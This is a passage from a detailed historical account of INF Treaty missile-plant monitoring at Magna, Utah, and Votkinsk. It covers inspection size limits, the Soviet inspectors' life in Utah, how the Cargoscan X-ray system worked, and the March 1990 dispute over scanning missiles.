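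The Soviet team's monitoring building arrived by air in late July, in four prefabricated sections, with two small booths for the other exits. American officials inspected everything at the airport. By mid-October, the team was watching the portal from the new building, although some of the equipment took more than a year to install. The list of Soviet equipment in the Memorandum of Agreement is much shorter than the American one and includes television cameras to measure vehicles, infrared and magnetic sensors to detect them, traffic lights and a personal computer.

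Hercules had to declare any cargo at least 3.68 metres long and at least 1.02 metres in diameter, the dimensions of the first stage of a Pershing II.

This threshold exempted most traffic from a search. Cars and small vans could drive on after a glance because a first stage would not fit inside them. Inspectors could look into a truck that was large enough, but they had to let it go if they saw no object or container of the relevant size. They needed to measure only the remaining cargo.

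At 450 vehicles a week, the inspectors would have watched about 23,000 leave in a year. Searching them all thoroughly would have slowed the plant badly, and the protocol required inspectors to avoid unnecessary delays. The threshold also meant that Hercules did not have to present its smaller motors for measurement.

When a large motor came out, the inspectors wore anti-static suits to examine it, presumably because a spark near solid fuel could be dangerous. They measured each dimension at least twice, under procedures that the U.S. and Soviet governments later put in the memorandum. If two results were within 1 percent of each other, they averaged them. One percent of the length of a Pershing first stage was less than four centimetres. American escorts watched and confirmed the measurements.

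In December 1989, the memorandum reduced the length limit from 3.68 to 3.25 metres and left the diameter limit unchanged. The reason may have been that a first stage without its nozzle or other end parts could have been shorter than the old limit. Hercules now also had to show the inspectors any wide enough motor between 3.25 and 3.68 metres long.

The original limit also left the same gap as at Votkinsk, because a Pershing II's second stage was shorter than its first and so could leave without inspection.

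Under the memorandum, inspectors at Votkinsk were to look inside railcars at least 14 metres long and road vehicles with cargo sections at least that long. This limit was much higher than Magna's, which makes sense because Votkinsk only assembled missiles, using motors from other factories, and would not normally have shipped out a single motor. Magna's finished product was the motor itself, so a limit designed to catch whole missiles would have been useless there.

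### Why the Soviet side did without an imaging machine

The Soviet Union reserved the right to install an imaging machine at Magna but did not install one. The memorandum suggests this was because Soviet inspectors could directly see and measure every missile or stage above the size limit in return for not installing imaging equipment. If a motor was in a shipping container, the plant opened the container.

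The inspectors had the motor in front of them, so they would have learned little more about its dimensions from an image. Under the memorandum, their side would also have had to pay to construct a building for the machine. The Soviet government did not offer the same access at Votkinsk, where the Americans could have no more than eight canisters opened each year. The Americans therefore had a much stronger reason to want an imaging machine.

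Direct viewing probably suited Hercules too, because a person standing beside a motor sees mainly its casing. An image of the interior could have shown the shape of the fuel, which strongly affects how a solid-fuel motor burns.

Either government could cancel the direct viewing arrangement, but it would continue for at least nine months, or longer if a Soviet imaging machine was not yet working. The memorandum outlines such a machine, with a nominal resolution no better than ten millimetres. The two governments had not agreed on its radiation source.

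### Fears of spying and the escorts' job

Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted in early 1988 that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, while the United States would send hired technicians. The Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper, reported in 2001 that Hatch had worried about defence companies within the inspectors' 31-mile travel limit. That limit included Salt Lake City, the state's largest city, which is about 15 miles from Magna.

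Hatch had reason to worry about what visiting Soviet officers might see, but he overstated the difference between the two teams. Although Hughes technicians filled most of the American places at Votkinsk, both of the first American commanders there had been military attachés in Moscow, a job that normally includes gathering information about the host country's forces.

The main precaution was to escort the inspectors. Lajoie said that about 30 Americans accompanied the 30 Soviets at Magna. He also said that Soviet inspectors had somewhat fewer privileges than diplomats, so American officials could search their luggage. Before the first team arrived, he told local reporters that the escorts would "make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

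The memorandum later added narrower restrictions. The inspectors' patrol radios could operate on only one agreed frequency, and American officials could examine the radios at any time. Patrols could check only whether the fence was intact and whether anyone had moved an object over or through it. The team leader or a deputy could visit the Soviet embassy in Washington at most once a week, with one other inspector. The Americans could search their baggage on these trips, but not their papers.

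These rules limited where inspectors could go and what equipment they could use, but inspectors could still remember what they saw through a car window. The United States later allowed them to visit national parks throughout Utah with an escort, which suggests that it had become less worried about their travel.

Few people in Magna seem to have shared Hatch's alarm. Time magazine found the town "unfazed" by the prospect of Soviet neighbours when the treaty was concluded. The Deseret News' *Utah Welcomes Soviet Inspectors* reported that 13 cheering schoolchildren met Samarin's team with a banner and 1,000 folded paper cranes when it landed in Salt Lake City. The president of a local school's parent-teacher association hoped the inspectors would visit so that the children would "understand that Russians are people too".

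So many invitations followed that handling them became part of the escorts' work. The Soviet team chief decided which to accept, and the On-Site Inspection Agency provided transport and escorts. Visits to private homes were forbidden. In the first two months, the inspectors spoke to service clubs, community groups and business organisations. They also visited a Unitarian church, where they answered questions about life in the Soviet Union. They particularly liked sports events.

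### Reciprocity between the two sites

Lajoie welcomed his agency's double role as inspector and escort because it let him influence both halves of a treaty in which reciprocity mattered so much. If his staff refused the Soviet inspectors something in Utah, American inspectors could expect a similar refusal at Votkinsk.

The two governments began comparing the sites before either team moved in. On 4 and 5 February 1988, three American officials went to Votkinsk to discuss what their inspectors would need. Two weeks later, Vladimir Sadovnikov, the head of the Votkinsk production association, came to Magna to discuss site preparation and medical care. In April, another Soviet delegation toured the Hercules plant and then went to New Mexico to see a full-scale model of the equipment the Americans proposed for Votkinsk. An American group visited Votkinsk about two weeks later.

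The two inspection agencies agreed that the inspected party would build permanent homes for the inspectors within the first year and the inspecting party would pay for them. American officials offered the Soviet team two choices, and it picked a five-acre site in West Jordan, about eight miles southeast of Magna.

The Soviet inspectors' housing complex in West Jordan cost $1.6 million and had a clubhouse, swimming pool, spa, jogging path and tennis court, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists. Until it was ready, the inspectors lived in an apartment complex in Salt Lake City. They moved to West Jordan on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans at Votkinsk moved into their permanent quarters.

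Living conditions at the two sites were unequal, even though the arrangement was reciprocal. The American compound at Votkinsk covered about half as much land as the Soviet one at Magna and had a sauna instead of a pool. The Americans also had less freedom to go out, because their hosts often refused requests to leave the compound. The Soviet inspectors needed their escorts' permission too, but they lived beside a large city where people often invited them out.

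The memorandum gave both sides many of the same smaller privileges. Each team got two direct telephone lines to its embassy, which the host paid to install and operate. Each host also built the other side's storage building and provided free transport within 50 kilometres of the site. When the Americans gained permission to bring monitoring equipment to Moscow in their largest cargo aircraft, the C-5, the Soviet Union gained the right to fly its An-124 to California.

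The two governments made exceptions where the sites differed. For example, the United States supplied the lighting both for its own inspection area at Votkinsk and for the Soviet inspectors at Magna.

Some private companies also thought that good treatment would bring benefits. General Dynamics hosted Soviet inspectors on short visits to its San Diego plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reports that the company served them swordfish and fresh fruit but declined a request for vodka. Roos, who planned the visits for the company, believed that news of the first one had reached the Soviet Union and set the tone for later inspections in both countries. He had no direct way of knowing this, but officials at Votkinsk were certainly paying attention to how Americans treated Soviet inspectors.

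They raised the subject often with Englund and Connell, the two American commanders. When the colonels returned to Washington between tours, they often flew on to Magna to see for themselves how the Soviet team was being treated.

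## How the Cargoscan X-ray machine was meant to work

Cargoscan was an industrial X-ray machine that would let American inspectors at Votkinsk measure the length and diameter of every missile's second stage without opening the canister. Soviet inspectors at Magna could measure rocket motors directly. Cargoscan could have revealed much more about a missile than these dimensions, so many of the rules that the two governments agreed in 1989 limited what it could record.

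Three American companies supplied Cargoscan, according to the equipment list in the U.S.-Soviet Memorandum of Agreement. Bechtel National supplied the system as a whole, American Science and Engineering the imaging equipment, and Varian Associates the X-ray source, a Linatron 3000.

### Making an image of a closed railcar

A Linatron is a linear accelerator, which drives electrons down a straight tube into a metal target. The electrons give off X-rays as the metal stops them. Cargoscan's X-rays had energies of up to 9 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with about 0.1 MeV for a hospital X-ray. Higher-energy X-rays generally pass through thick objects more easily, but few of Cargoscan's came close to the maximum. In the memorandum's spectrum, 61 percent of the photons (individual packets of radiation) had less than 0.9 MeV, and under 4 percent had more than 4 MeV.

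The X-rays left the source as a thin vertical fan. At the near wall of the railcar, at least three metres from the source, the fan was no more than 1.6 centimetres wide. It spread through 28.5 degrees from top to bottom, which works out at about 2.3 metres tall in the middle of the car, just enough to cover a canister a little over two metres in diameter. An array of detectors recorded the X-rays that came through.

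The fan covered only a narrow slice of the missile at a time, so a cable pulled the railcar past it and the machine built up the image line by line. The source fired 50 or 60 pulses a second, depending on the electricity supply, and the car normally moved at 15 or 18 centimetres a second to match, so that it travelled three millimetres between pulses.

Each pixel needed three pulses and had a nominal size of 7.2 millimetres, but at normal speed three pulses would cover nine millimetres. They would cover 7.2 millimetres only at the slowest speed the memorandum allowed, 20 percent below normal.

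The memorandum does not specify what the detectors were made of. *Material Discrimination Technology for Cargo Inspection with Pulse-to-pulse Linear Electron Accelerator*, by Ogorodnikov, Apevalov and colleagues, describes a later cargo scanner that uses crystals that glow when X-rays strike them, with a light sensor behind each one. Cargoscan's detectors may have worked the same way.

### How much of the beam crossed the fuel

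A missile stage full of solid fuel absorbs most of the X-rays that enter it. The fraction that crosses without being absorbed or scattered is

*e*^(−*μρx*),

where *μ* measures how strongly the material weakens X-rays of a given energy, *ρ* is its density and *x* is the distance through it.

The figures below are estimates for the SS-20 stage, which was 1.47 metres across according to the treaty's data tables, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*. They assume that the fuel has a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre and weakens X-rays about as much as aluminium does, gram for gram. They ignore the railcar, canister and motor casing, and the hollow core that solid-fuel motors usually have.

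| X-ray energy | Crossing the full 147 cm | Crossing 48 cm near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MeV | 1 photon in 12 million | 1 in 200 |
| 3 MeV | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 9 MeV | 1 in 530 | 1 in 8 |

At 3 MeV, for example, *μ* is about 0.0354 square centimetres per gram. Multiplying by the density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre and the distance of 48 centimetres gives 3.06, and *e*^(−3.06) is about 0.047, so about 1 photon in 21 would cross. Across Cargoscan's whole spectrum, roughly 1 photon in 70 would cross the 48 centimetres, but only about 1 in 20,000 would cross the full width.

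The shorter path matters because the Soviet Union allowed imaging only near the top and bottom edges of the missile, where a horizontal ray cuts through a thin part of the cylinder. The Soviet side wanted this restriction to protect the design, but it also made the missile much easier to X-ray.

Malyshev, Sidorov and colleagues report in *The IDK-6/9MeV Linear Electron Accelerator and Its Application in the Customs Inspection* that their modern customs scanner can penetrate more than 30 centimetres of steel at 6 MeV. A beam crossing the full width of the stage would pass through material equivalent by weight to about 34 centimetres of steel, and a beam near the edge to about 11 centimetres. Cargoscan would therefore have had plenty of power for the edges, but a clear view through the centre would have been difficult to get.

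The memorandum capped the source's output at 670 rads a minute, measured one metre away, on a 50-hertz supply. At that output, a point on the near wall of the railcar would have received an estimated 0.13 rad as it crossed the beam. An abdominal CT scan typically gives a patient several times as much. The scientist who warned Maynard Glitman that such a machine would cook everything as far as the Urals had overstated the danger.

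### What the image could show

An image of the whole missile would have shown whether it was an SS-25, which had three stages, or an SS-20, which had two. But it might also have shown how Soviet engineers had arranged the motors, the connections between stages and the front section, so the two governments agreed on a much smaller image.

Inspectors could image only what lay more than 69.5 centimetres above or below the missile's lengthwise centre line, out to the surface of the canister. The middle 1.39 metres stayed hidden. If an SS-20 had been inside, only about four centimetres of its second stage would have shown at the top and another four at the bottom.

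The scan covered a length of 3.39 metres and took about 20 seconds. It took in the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at the end where imaging began and 7 centimetres at the other. If the canister was the same size as an SS-20's, inspectors saw about 6 percent of the canister's area as viewed from the side.

This was still enough to measure the stage. Both ends of the motor casing curve inward, and the image had to include the four points where those curves crossed the two lines. Inspectors could use these points to locate the ends of the straight section. They could find the diameter from the top and bottom edges without seeing anything between them.

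The hidden middle contained the core of the fuel, so the image did not show the core's shape. Because the source and detectors also had to stay fixed during the scan, inspectors got a view from only one angle. They could not combine several views into a cross-section, as a medical CT scanner does.

Because so little of the missile was visible, the 20-centimetre difference in length between the two second stages became decisive. It spanned 22 pixels at normal speed, or 28 at the nominal pixel size. The memorandum did not set an accuracy for the length measurement, but misplacing each end by a full pixel would have caused an error of less than two centimetres. The width of the beam would have blurred the ends somewhat, but even a five-centimetre error would have left the two missiles easy to tell apart.

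The car's speed could have caused a larger error. If the car moved 6.5 percent slower than the machine assumed, an SS-20's second stage would have taken as long to pass as an SS-25's and looked the same length. The permitted speeds varied by much more than that, so the machine presumably had to track the car's actual movement. It also mattered that American inspectors controlled the cable and calibrated the machine before each scan.

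The plant's staff chose where along the railcar the image began and ended, but this would not have helped them hide an SS-20. An image of the missile's second stage would have shown its ends too close together, and an image of the first stage, which was more than eight metres long, could not have included both ends.

A new two-stage missile made from the SS-25 would have been harder to detect. Soviet engineers had made the SS-20 from an earlier intercontinental missile in the same way. The new missile would have had a 307-centimetre second stage, so it could have passed the Cargoscan test. Inspectors would have had to open its canister and notice that the third stage was missing.

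### From a treaty clause to a working machine

The treaty's inspection protocol gave each country the right to install "non-damaging image producing equipment". This wording did not commit the Americans to X-rays, which was useful because, as Glitman told ADST, the machine did not yet exist. But the two governments still had to agree on the equipment and how inspectors would use it.

In 1986, before the treaty, the Office of the Secretary of Defense urgently asked for a full-scale demonstration of factory monitoring, and Sandia built one in Albuquerque in three months, according to Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*. The demonstration's infrared beams and scales could not identify a missile inside a closed canister.

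The model that a Soviet delegation saw in Albuquerque in April 1988 included the scanning equipment. Two weeks later, Soviet officials showed Americans visiting Votkinsk their own proposed device for measuring a missile stage, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments had therefore started comparing methods before the treaty took effect.

Progress was slow after that. Soviet engineers spent part of the first treaty year laying the foundation, building a railway spur and putting up a shielding wall. In June 1989, Soviet officials had not approved the technical documents, the buildings were unfinished and the machine was still in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans also had to run safety tests and get Soviet approval of the equipment and procedures before they could scan a missile.

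Construction sped up that summer. By mid-November all the modules were in place, and Soviet officials said final installation could go ahead. Ambassadors Steven Steiner and Mikhail Streltsov signed the memorandum in Geneva on 21 December. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Linatron was installed the following month, and that American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

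The treaty required each host to let the other side set up its permanent monitoring system within six months, by December 1988. Cargoscan came more than a year after that deadline. The memorandum confirmed that either side could still install agreed equipment after the six months had passed.

The technology later had a civilian use. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes an X-ray system at the Port of Tacoma, Washington, as a direct descendant of the one at Votkinsk. The Tacoma system inspected 2,676 cargoes during the test. Port inspectors, however, generally want to see as much of the cargo as possible.

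### The rules for a scan

The memorandum allowed inspectors to scan only canisters that the plant had declared to contain a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. After the usual measurement of the canister, plant staff closed the railcar and put markers on the outside to show where the X-ray beam should start and stop. They also gave the inspectors the data needed to set the height of the detectors.

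The inspectors adjusted the machine while Soviet officials watched and checked the settings. The inspectors had to tell the Soviet side before switching on the X-ray source, even for a test. Soviet officials could use their own instruments to measure the beam and confirm when it was on. The inspectors then attached the car to the cable, turned on the beam at the first marker and turned it off at the second.

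Small radiation detectors on the side of the railcar showed whether the X-rays had strayed outside the agreed area. Both parties controlled the container that held these detectors. Before a scan, they confirmed that every detector read zero, then chose two at random and exposed them to a known dose to check their accuracy. Plant staff attached the detectors while the inspectors watched, placing some inside the agreed area and some outside it. After the scan, both parties read the results. The plant could also shield the parts of the missile that the inspectors had no right to image.

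If the scan covered too much, the inspectors had to erase the image from the machine's memory while Soviet officials watched, scan the missile again and explain the incident in the monthly report. Erasing the image protected the missile's design only if nobody had already studied or copied it, so the Soviet officials' presence in the room mattered.

The inspectors could permanently store the approved images at the portal. They also made two paper copies of each, which an inspector and a Soviet escort signed for the monthly report. Sandia noted that no data would be transmitted off site under the INF Treaty, so specialists in Washington presumably had to work from the paper copies.

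The rules also limited how long a fault could delay a shipment. If the inspectors could not repair the machine within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. However, if the scan had not yet begun and the fault was caused by the Soviet side or by events outside either side's control, the car had to wait until the machine worked. These exceptions removed an obvious reason to sabotage the machine, but the Americans would have had to show who was responsible.

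The inspectors might judge an image too unclear to rule out an SS-20, while the plant insisted that the machine was working properly. The two governments agreed to settle such cases with "objective criteria", but left their inspectors and officials to work out the criteria when they installed the machine.

They also had three months after installation to finish testing two types of radiation detector for the railcar. The Americans had to hand over and discuss the operating manuals before using the equipment. If the Soviet side established that it could do anything unrelated to the treaty's inspection requirements, the Americans had to stop using it and take it home.

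In January 1990, the Americans had a working machine and a signed agreement, but the two sides still had to settle practical details. In late February, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to operate Cargoscan, including its storage of images on magnetic tape, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

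## The Cargoscan dispute of February and March 1990

Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson of the US Army returned to Votkinsk in February 1990 for his second turn as American commander. That month the Americans told the plant that Cargoscan was ready and that every missile leaving the gate would now have to go through it. Soviet officials disagreed that it was ready, and when a missile came out on 1 March, they refused to let the Americans X-ray it. The missile stood in a building in the American compound for eight days and then left without a scan. Lifflander (2015), one of the inspectors, calls the episode the "Votkinsk missile crisis". By the end of March the two sides had agreed on changes, and the Americans were scanning missiles.

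### What the Soviet officials objected to

In late February, Soviet officials questioned the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety procedures. According to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Peterson answered them point by point, citing the treaty and the Memorandum of Agreement, but the officials still disagreed. The history does not explain why they questioned each item, but the Memorandum's rules suggest some reasons.

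Peterson had a good answer about the tapes, because the Memorandum let inspectors keep approved images at the portal permanently. But the inspectors had to erase any image that showed too much, and a copy on tape would have survived the erasure. The officials probably wanted to know when the machine wrote to tape and who would keep the reels.

The Memorandum had also left some joint procedures to the people at the site, including how to judge whether an image was clear enough. If they had not settled this by late February, an argument over a blurred image could have left a missile stuck at the gate.

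The safety objection may have concerned the missile as well as the people around it. Lifflander wrote in The Moscow Times that the Soviet side was wary of what such a powerful X-ray would do to the solid fuel. This was probably the weakest of their worries, because the dose was small and manufacturers routinely X-ray solid-fuel motors to look for cracks. Still, the plant was responsible for the missile, and nobody had put an SS-25 through this machine before.

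The officials also feared that the X-rays would reveal details of the missile's design. The SS-25 was a current weapon, and most of the missiles leaving Votkinsk would presumably be aimed at the United States. The Memorandum limited the image to two narrow strips, but Soviet officials had to confirm that the machine recorded nothing else.

Ritter (2022), in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*, writes that the United States had turned an untested idea into a monitoring post so quickly that it lacked detailed blueprints and design drawings. Without them, it could not easily show that the equipment collected only the data the treaty required. Ritter was an inspector at Votkinsk, and his article promotes his book about the post, but here he is criticising his own side. Hughes had also shipped the rest of the monitoring equipment before its drawings were ready.

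### Who could declare the machine ready

Peterson held that the two governments had already settled the matter. The treaty gave inspectors the right to make images of missiles leaving the plant. The Memorandum, which both governments had signed only two months earlier, set out how to do it. American experts had tested the machine and found that it worked.

The Americans also had a practical reason not to wait. If Soviet officials could put off scanning for as long as they had questions, the delay could last indefinitely, while missiles kept leaving for mobile units, where Cargoscan could not scan them. The machine was already more than a year behind the treaty's schedule.

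The Soviet officials replied, in effect, that the Americans could not put the machine into service on their own authority. They had some grounds for this, since the Americans needed Soviet approval of the equipment and procedures before they could scan a missile. Under the Memorandum, the two sides also had until April to finish testing the radiation detectors for the railcar. If the tests were unfinished on 1 March, the plant had no agreed way to check that the beam had stayed where it should.

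The Soviet side could also point out that for the previous 20 months missiles had left Votkinsk without a scan, while the inspectors relied on outside measurements and occasional openings. If Cargoscan was not yet in service, sending out a few more missiles under the old arrangement did not obviously breach the treaty.

The two sides agreed that the United States had a right to image missiles but disagreed about when that right began. The Soviet case for taking more time to study the machine looks reasonable. It is harder to defend the plant's decision to send missiles out before it had finished, since it could have held them back.

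### From 1 March to 9 March

On Thursday 1 March, plant officials declared that a railcar carrying a missile was coming out. The inspectors knew there would be a conflict as soon as they saw the grey, six-axle car leave the gate. They climbed in and measured the canister as usual. The lights failed briefly while they were edging along it, and Lifflander remembered standing in the dark and wondering whether the diplomats would find a compromise.

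Once the inspectors had confirmed that the car held a missile, Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviet officials would not move it into the Cargoscan building.

The Americans were unarmed and could not stop a train, so the officials could have sent the car on. Instead, the two sides agreed to move it into the heated building where inspectors looked into opened canisters. This was a sensible place for the missile, because the plant had shipped it as far as the portal and the Americans had kept it in sight. According to The Moscow Times, the White House had asked the Kremlin for a time-out. Senior officials in both capitals then had time to consider the problem.

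They took eight days. Inspectors and Soviet guards watched the railcar together, and the guards put their weapons on the floor while everyone threw a foam football around.

The plant's managers had more to worry about. A revered former director had killed himself the week before, and the Defence Ministry, which was buying the missile, had made clear that it would fine the plant for late delivery. Plant officials told the Americans that the plant now owed $27,000 in fines and asked, only half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay. The American post cost about that much to run for one day, according to the lower of the Congressional Budget Office's estimates. But nearly everyone in Votkinsk depended on the plant for a living, and Lifflander thought its managers took the fines seriously.

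On the evening of Friday 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar out of the American area immediately and that more railcars would leave without a scan.

Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty right to image the missile. He had photographs taken and asked the plant to open the canister, which the treaty let him do for a few missiles each year. Plant staff took off the end cover, and the inspectors shone their flashlights along the missile. They saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25.

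Lifflander adds that the Soviet officials then asked the Americans again to agree that the missile could leave unscanned. They evidently still wanted American consent, although they were prepared to go ahead without it. The car rolled away into the woods. Later that day two more railcars carrying missiles left the plant unscanned. American inspectors measured both by hand and objected to the lack of a scan.

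The inspectors therefore knew much more about the first missile than about the other two, whose stages they had not been able to count. The official history does not explain why Peterson left the other canisters unopened. He may have used up that year's allowance or wanted to save what was left of it.

Neither of the two missiles was probably an SS-20, since the plant had just drawn both governments' attention to its gate and this would have been a bad time to smuggle one out. But Cargoscan was meant to keep the Americans from having to rely on this kind of inference.

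### Whether the guards drew their pistols

The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak gave a much more alarming version in The Washington Post. They wrote that Soviet guards "drew their pistols against unarmed U.S. technicians". Lifflander quotes the line in The Moscow Times and calls the claim hysterical. He writes that the soldiers with the railcar carried rifles, not pistols, and never pointed them at anyone.

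Lifflander is the better witness because he helped measure the canister on 1 March, watched the car leave on 9 March, and describes the guards' ordinary weapons correctly. But he wrote his account 25 years later, in an article about how well the two sides had worked together, and he could not have seen every guard at every moment.

The American government's accounts support him. The official history calls the events of 9 March "extremely serious" and lists what the Soviet side did wrong that day, but it does not mention drawn weapons. The entry on Cargoscan in the administration's March 1993 compliance report to Congress, which Hafemeister excerpts, does not mention them either. If soldiers had threatened American inspectors with guns, that would have been more serious than refusing an X-ray, and there was every reason to include it in a report devoted mostly to Soviet misconduct.

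The columnists may have based their story on real events. Armed soldiers were beside the railcar, and the plant removed it despite American objections. Someone in Washington who heard this second-hand could easily have imagined a confrontation at gunpoint.

### Critics in Washington and Moscow

Opponents of the treaty in Washington had been using Cargoscan to argue against it for months before the dispute. Ritter writes that a group led by Senator Jesse Helms accused the American inspectors of incompetence and the Soviet side of noncompliance, and wanted the United States to abandon the treaty. He plainly despises the group, whose members he says were infected by "Cold War paranoia", so his account of their motives should be read with some caution. But Lifflander also recalled that Helms and others had cited the delayed machine as proof that nobody could verify a peace agreement.

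Helms had a point about the delay, but the Americans were partly responsible for it. The machine was still being tested in the United States in the summer of 1989, and Ritter writes that the testing and the missing drawings also delayed the Soviet construction work.

Helms's suspicion of the Soviet Union also looked more reasonable in early 1990, because the United States had just learned about the SS-23s in Eastern Europe. After failing to notice those, the administration would have found it awkward to explain why it was letting missiles leave Votkinsk unscanned when it had an X-ray machine beside the railway line.

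Ritter attributes the crisis to the conflict between this pressure to get the machine running and the Soviet insistence that it do nothing beyond what the treaty allowed. This plausibly explains the timing. With less pressure, the Americans might have spent March answering questions before demanding a scan. But they would have wanted to use the machine anyway, since they had considered it essential from the beginning.

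The treaty had critics in the Soviet Union as well. In March 1990 the foreign affairs journal *Mezhdunarodnaya Zhizn* published an article in which a military member of the Soviet parliament questioned whether the treaty had been wise. A translation appears in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990), a US government collection of translated foreign press articles published on 18 April.

The same collection suggests that the Soviet press paid little attention to the dispute. The translators included two items that the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* published on 7 March, while the railcar was standing in the American building. One was about new armour for an American tank and the other about an Austrian purchase of missiles. They listed nothing from the Soviet press about Votkinsk. They were selecting articles, so they could have passed over a report in a local paper, but a Soviet complaint about American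 X-rays was the kind of item their readers wanted.

Soviet silence would have been useful to both governments, because the plant's officials could change their minds about Cargoscan more easily if newspapers had not told the public that the machine threatened the country's secrets.

### Five days of talks at the plant

Secretary of State James Baker protested formally to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments then agreed to send experts to Votkinsk, and the experts arrived the week after the missiles left. George Look, who represented the Secretary of Defense on the Special Verification Commission, led the American group. Lev Kokurin, the defence industry's representative for Votkinsk, led the Soviet group.

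They spent five days going through Cargoscan's procedures and technical details with the people who had to work with it. Peterson took part, as did Colonel George Connell, a former commander of the post who now directed monitoring from the On-Site Inspection Agency, and Anatoly Tomilov of the Soviet Ministry of Defence Industries. Tomilov ran the plant department that carried out the treaty. Ritter says Tomilov and his deputy for technical security had been at the centre of every earlier controversy with the inspectors.

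The result was a set of "technical and operational steps" that met the Soviet concerns, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In return, the Soviet side agreed that Cargoscan could start operating. The March 1993 report to Congress similarly describes a bargain in which the United States modified procedures that the Soviet side had objected to.

Neither account lists the modifications, but they probably dealt with the matters the Soviet officials had raised in February, which would mean new rules for the tapes, the division of work during a scan and radiation safety. The official history says Cargoscan could still do everything the Memorandum allowed. The inspectors must therefore have kept the two strips of image they needed to measure the second stage, and the Soviet side must not have obtained a smaller or blurrier image.

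The accounts are so vague partly because the treaty forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned during inspections, even after they left the job. In 1991 the Defense Department objected when Ritter used old inspection reports in an article about the Votkinsk plant, and he gave up a planned book. He returned to the book only after the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Ritter credits much of the compromise to John Sartorius, a junior army officer and Russian linguist who knew the treaty exceptionally well, and writes that he "literally saved the treaty". The official history names only the more senior people at the talks, but this is weak evidence against Ritter's account, since junior officers often draft the documents their seniors sign.

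His larger claim, that the treaty was close to collapse, is more doubtful. Neither the official history nor Lifflander describes any move by either government to withdraw. Within days of Baker's protest, the Soviet government sent experts to make the machine acceptable, which suggests it did not intend to give up the treaty. Helms might have gained more support if missiles had kept leaving unscanned all summer, but they did not.

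By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles under the new procedures. The duty officer for the first scan was Stu O'Neal, who had also been on duty at the height of the standoff. Earlier he had been the first American to measure an SS-25's canister and the first to look inside one.

### "Ambiguity" or violation

Lifflander writes in The Moscow Times that the Americans declared the incident an "ambiguity" and not a violation. The report the administration sent to Congress three years later listed the incident as one of six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. It said that for ten days in March 1990 the Soviet side refused to allow X-ray images of missiles leaving Votkinsk.

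Both accounts may be right, because they seem to describe different stages of the case. In the treaty's inspection protocol, an ambiguity was a question that came up during an inspection. If the host could not clear it up on the spot, the inspectors could ask for photographs and have the question recorded in the inspection report. Peterson asked for photographs on 9 March, so he was probably following this procedure. Recording an ambiguity left the two governments to decide later whether anyone had broken the treaty.

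The word on the inspectors' form also made the incident sound milder than Peterson's statement that day. He had said outright that the Soviet side had denied the United States a treaty right. The American government was complaining about a breach from the start, and Baker took the protest to the foreign minister.

The administration's annual report on Soviet noncompliance came out in February 1991, after the incident but before the list of violations. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, President Bush (1991) named two subjects, the SS-23s in Eastern Europe and a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated an earlier treaty on missile defences. He wrote that several new compliance issues had arisen but did not identify them. Cargoscan may have been among them, but the letter does not show whether the administration was calling it a violation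 by then.

Officials later gave the incident little attention. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, reviewed 35 years of these reports in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. He singled out the SS-23s among the INF Treaty's early problems, did not mention Cargoscan, and said that all the early problems were eventually resolved. Ford was criticizing Russia's record, so he had no reason to play down an old violation that he considered important.

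Hafemeister, who worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1990 to 1992, thought the 1993 report made too much of all six violations. In his view none of them mattered militarily, and they came mostly from Soviet sloppiness and disagreements about procedure. The other violations included SS-20s parked temporarily just outside a destruction site, and errors in the Soviet Union's declared data, which it corrected. The committee's staff had wanted the report, and he was annoyed with the result. It had four pages on INF violations and a fifth of a page on Soviet compliance, although the Senate had asked for a comparison of the two.

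He is right that three unscanned missiles could not have changed the military balance, even if two of them had been SS-20s. But the Cargoscan dispute still seems a different kind of problem from the parked missiles. Inspectors could see and record a missile left in the wrong place for a few days. When the plant sent railcars out over American objections, it kept the inspectors from checking whether there was a violation to record. If it had continued, the United States would have lost its only means of checking every missile at Votkinsk.

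### Why it was over within a month

The inspectors opened the canister and saw that the missile had three stages, which made the first shipment a less urgent problem. Without that option, Peterson would have had to watch an unidentified missile leave after eight days of argument about whether he could identify it, and Baker would have had a much more serious problem to raise with Shevardnadze. Opening canisters was only a temporary substitute for Cargoscan, because the treaty allowed so few openings each year.

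Peterson could also act quickly. According to Lifflander, Washington had formally given the team at Votkinsk full authority to make decisions because the previous two years had gone well. That authority cannot have covered the whole dispute, because the White House was talking to the Kremlin and the final agreement needed delegations from both capitals. But it would explain how Peterson could respond to the Soviet announcement on the evening of 9 March by choosing an inspection on the spot, before the railcar left.

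Holding the talks at the plant probably saved time too. Such problems usually went to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, which had spent much of its first 18 months on monitoring at the two plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At Votkinsk the experts had the machine in front of them and could ask its operators what happened to a tape after a scan.

The most important reason may be that the Soviet objections were easy to satisfy. New rules for handling tapes were a small concession for the United States, and accepting the scans required no Soviet concession beyond those already made in the Memorandum. Other disputes were much harder to settle because one side had to give up something it had built. The United States objected to the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. In 2013 the United States complained to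 Russia about a new cruise missile that violated the INF Treaty. Russia denied the violation and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

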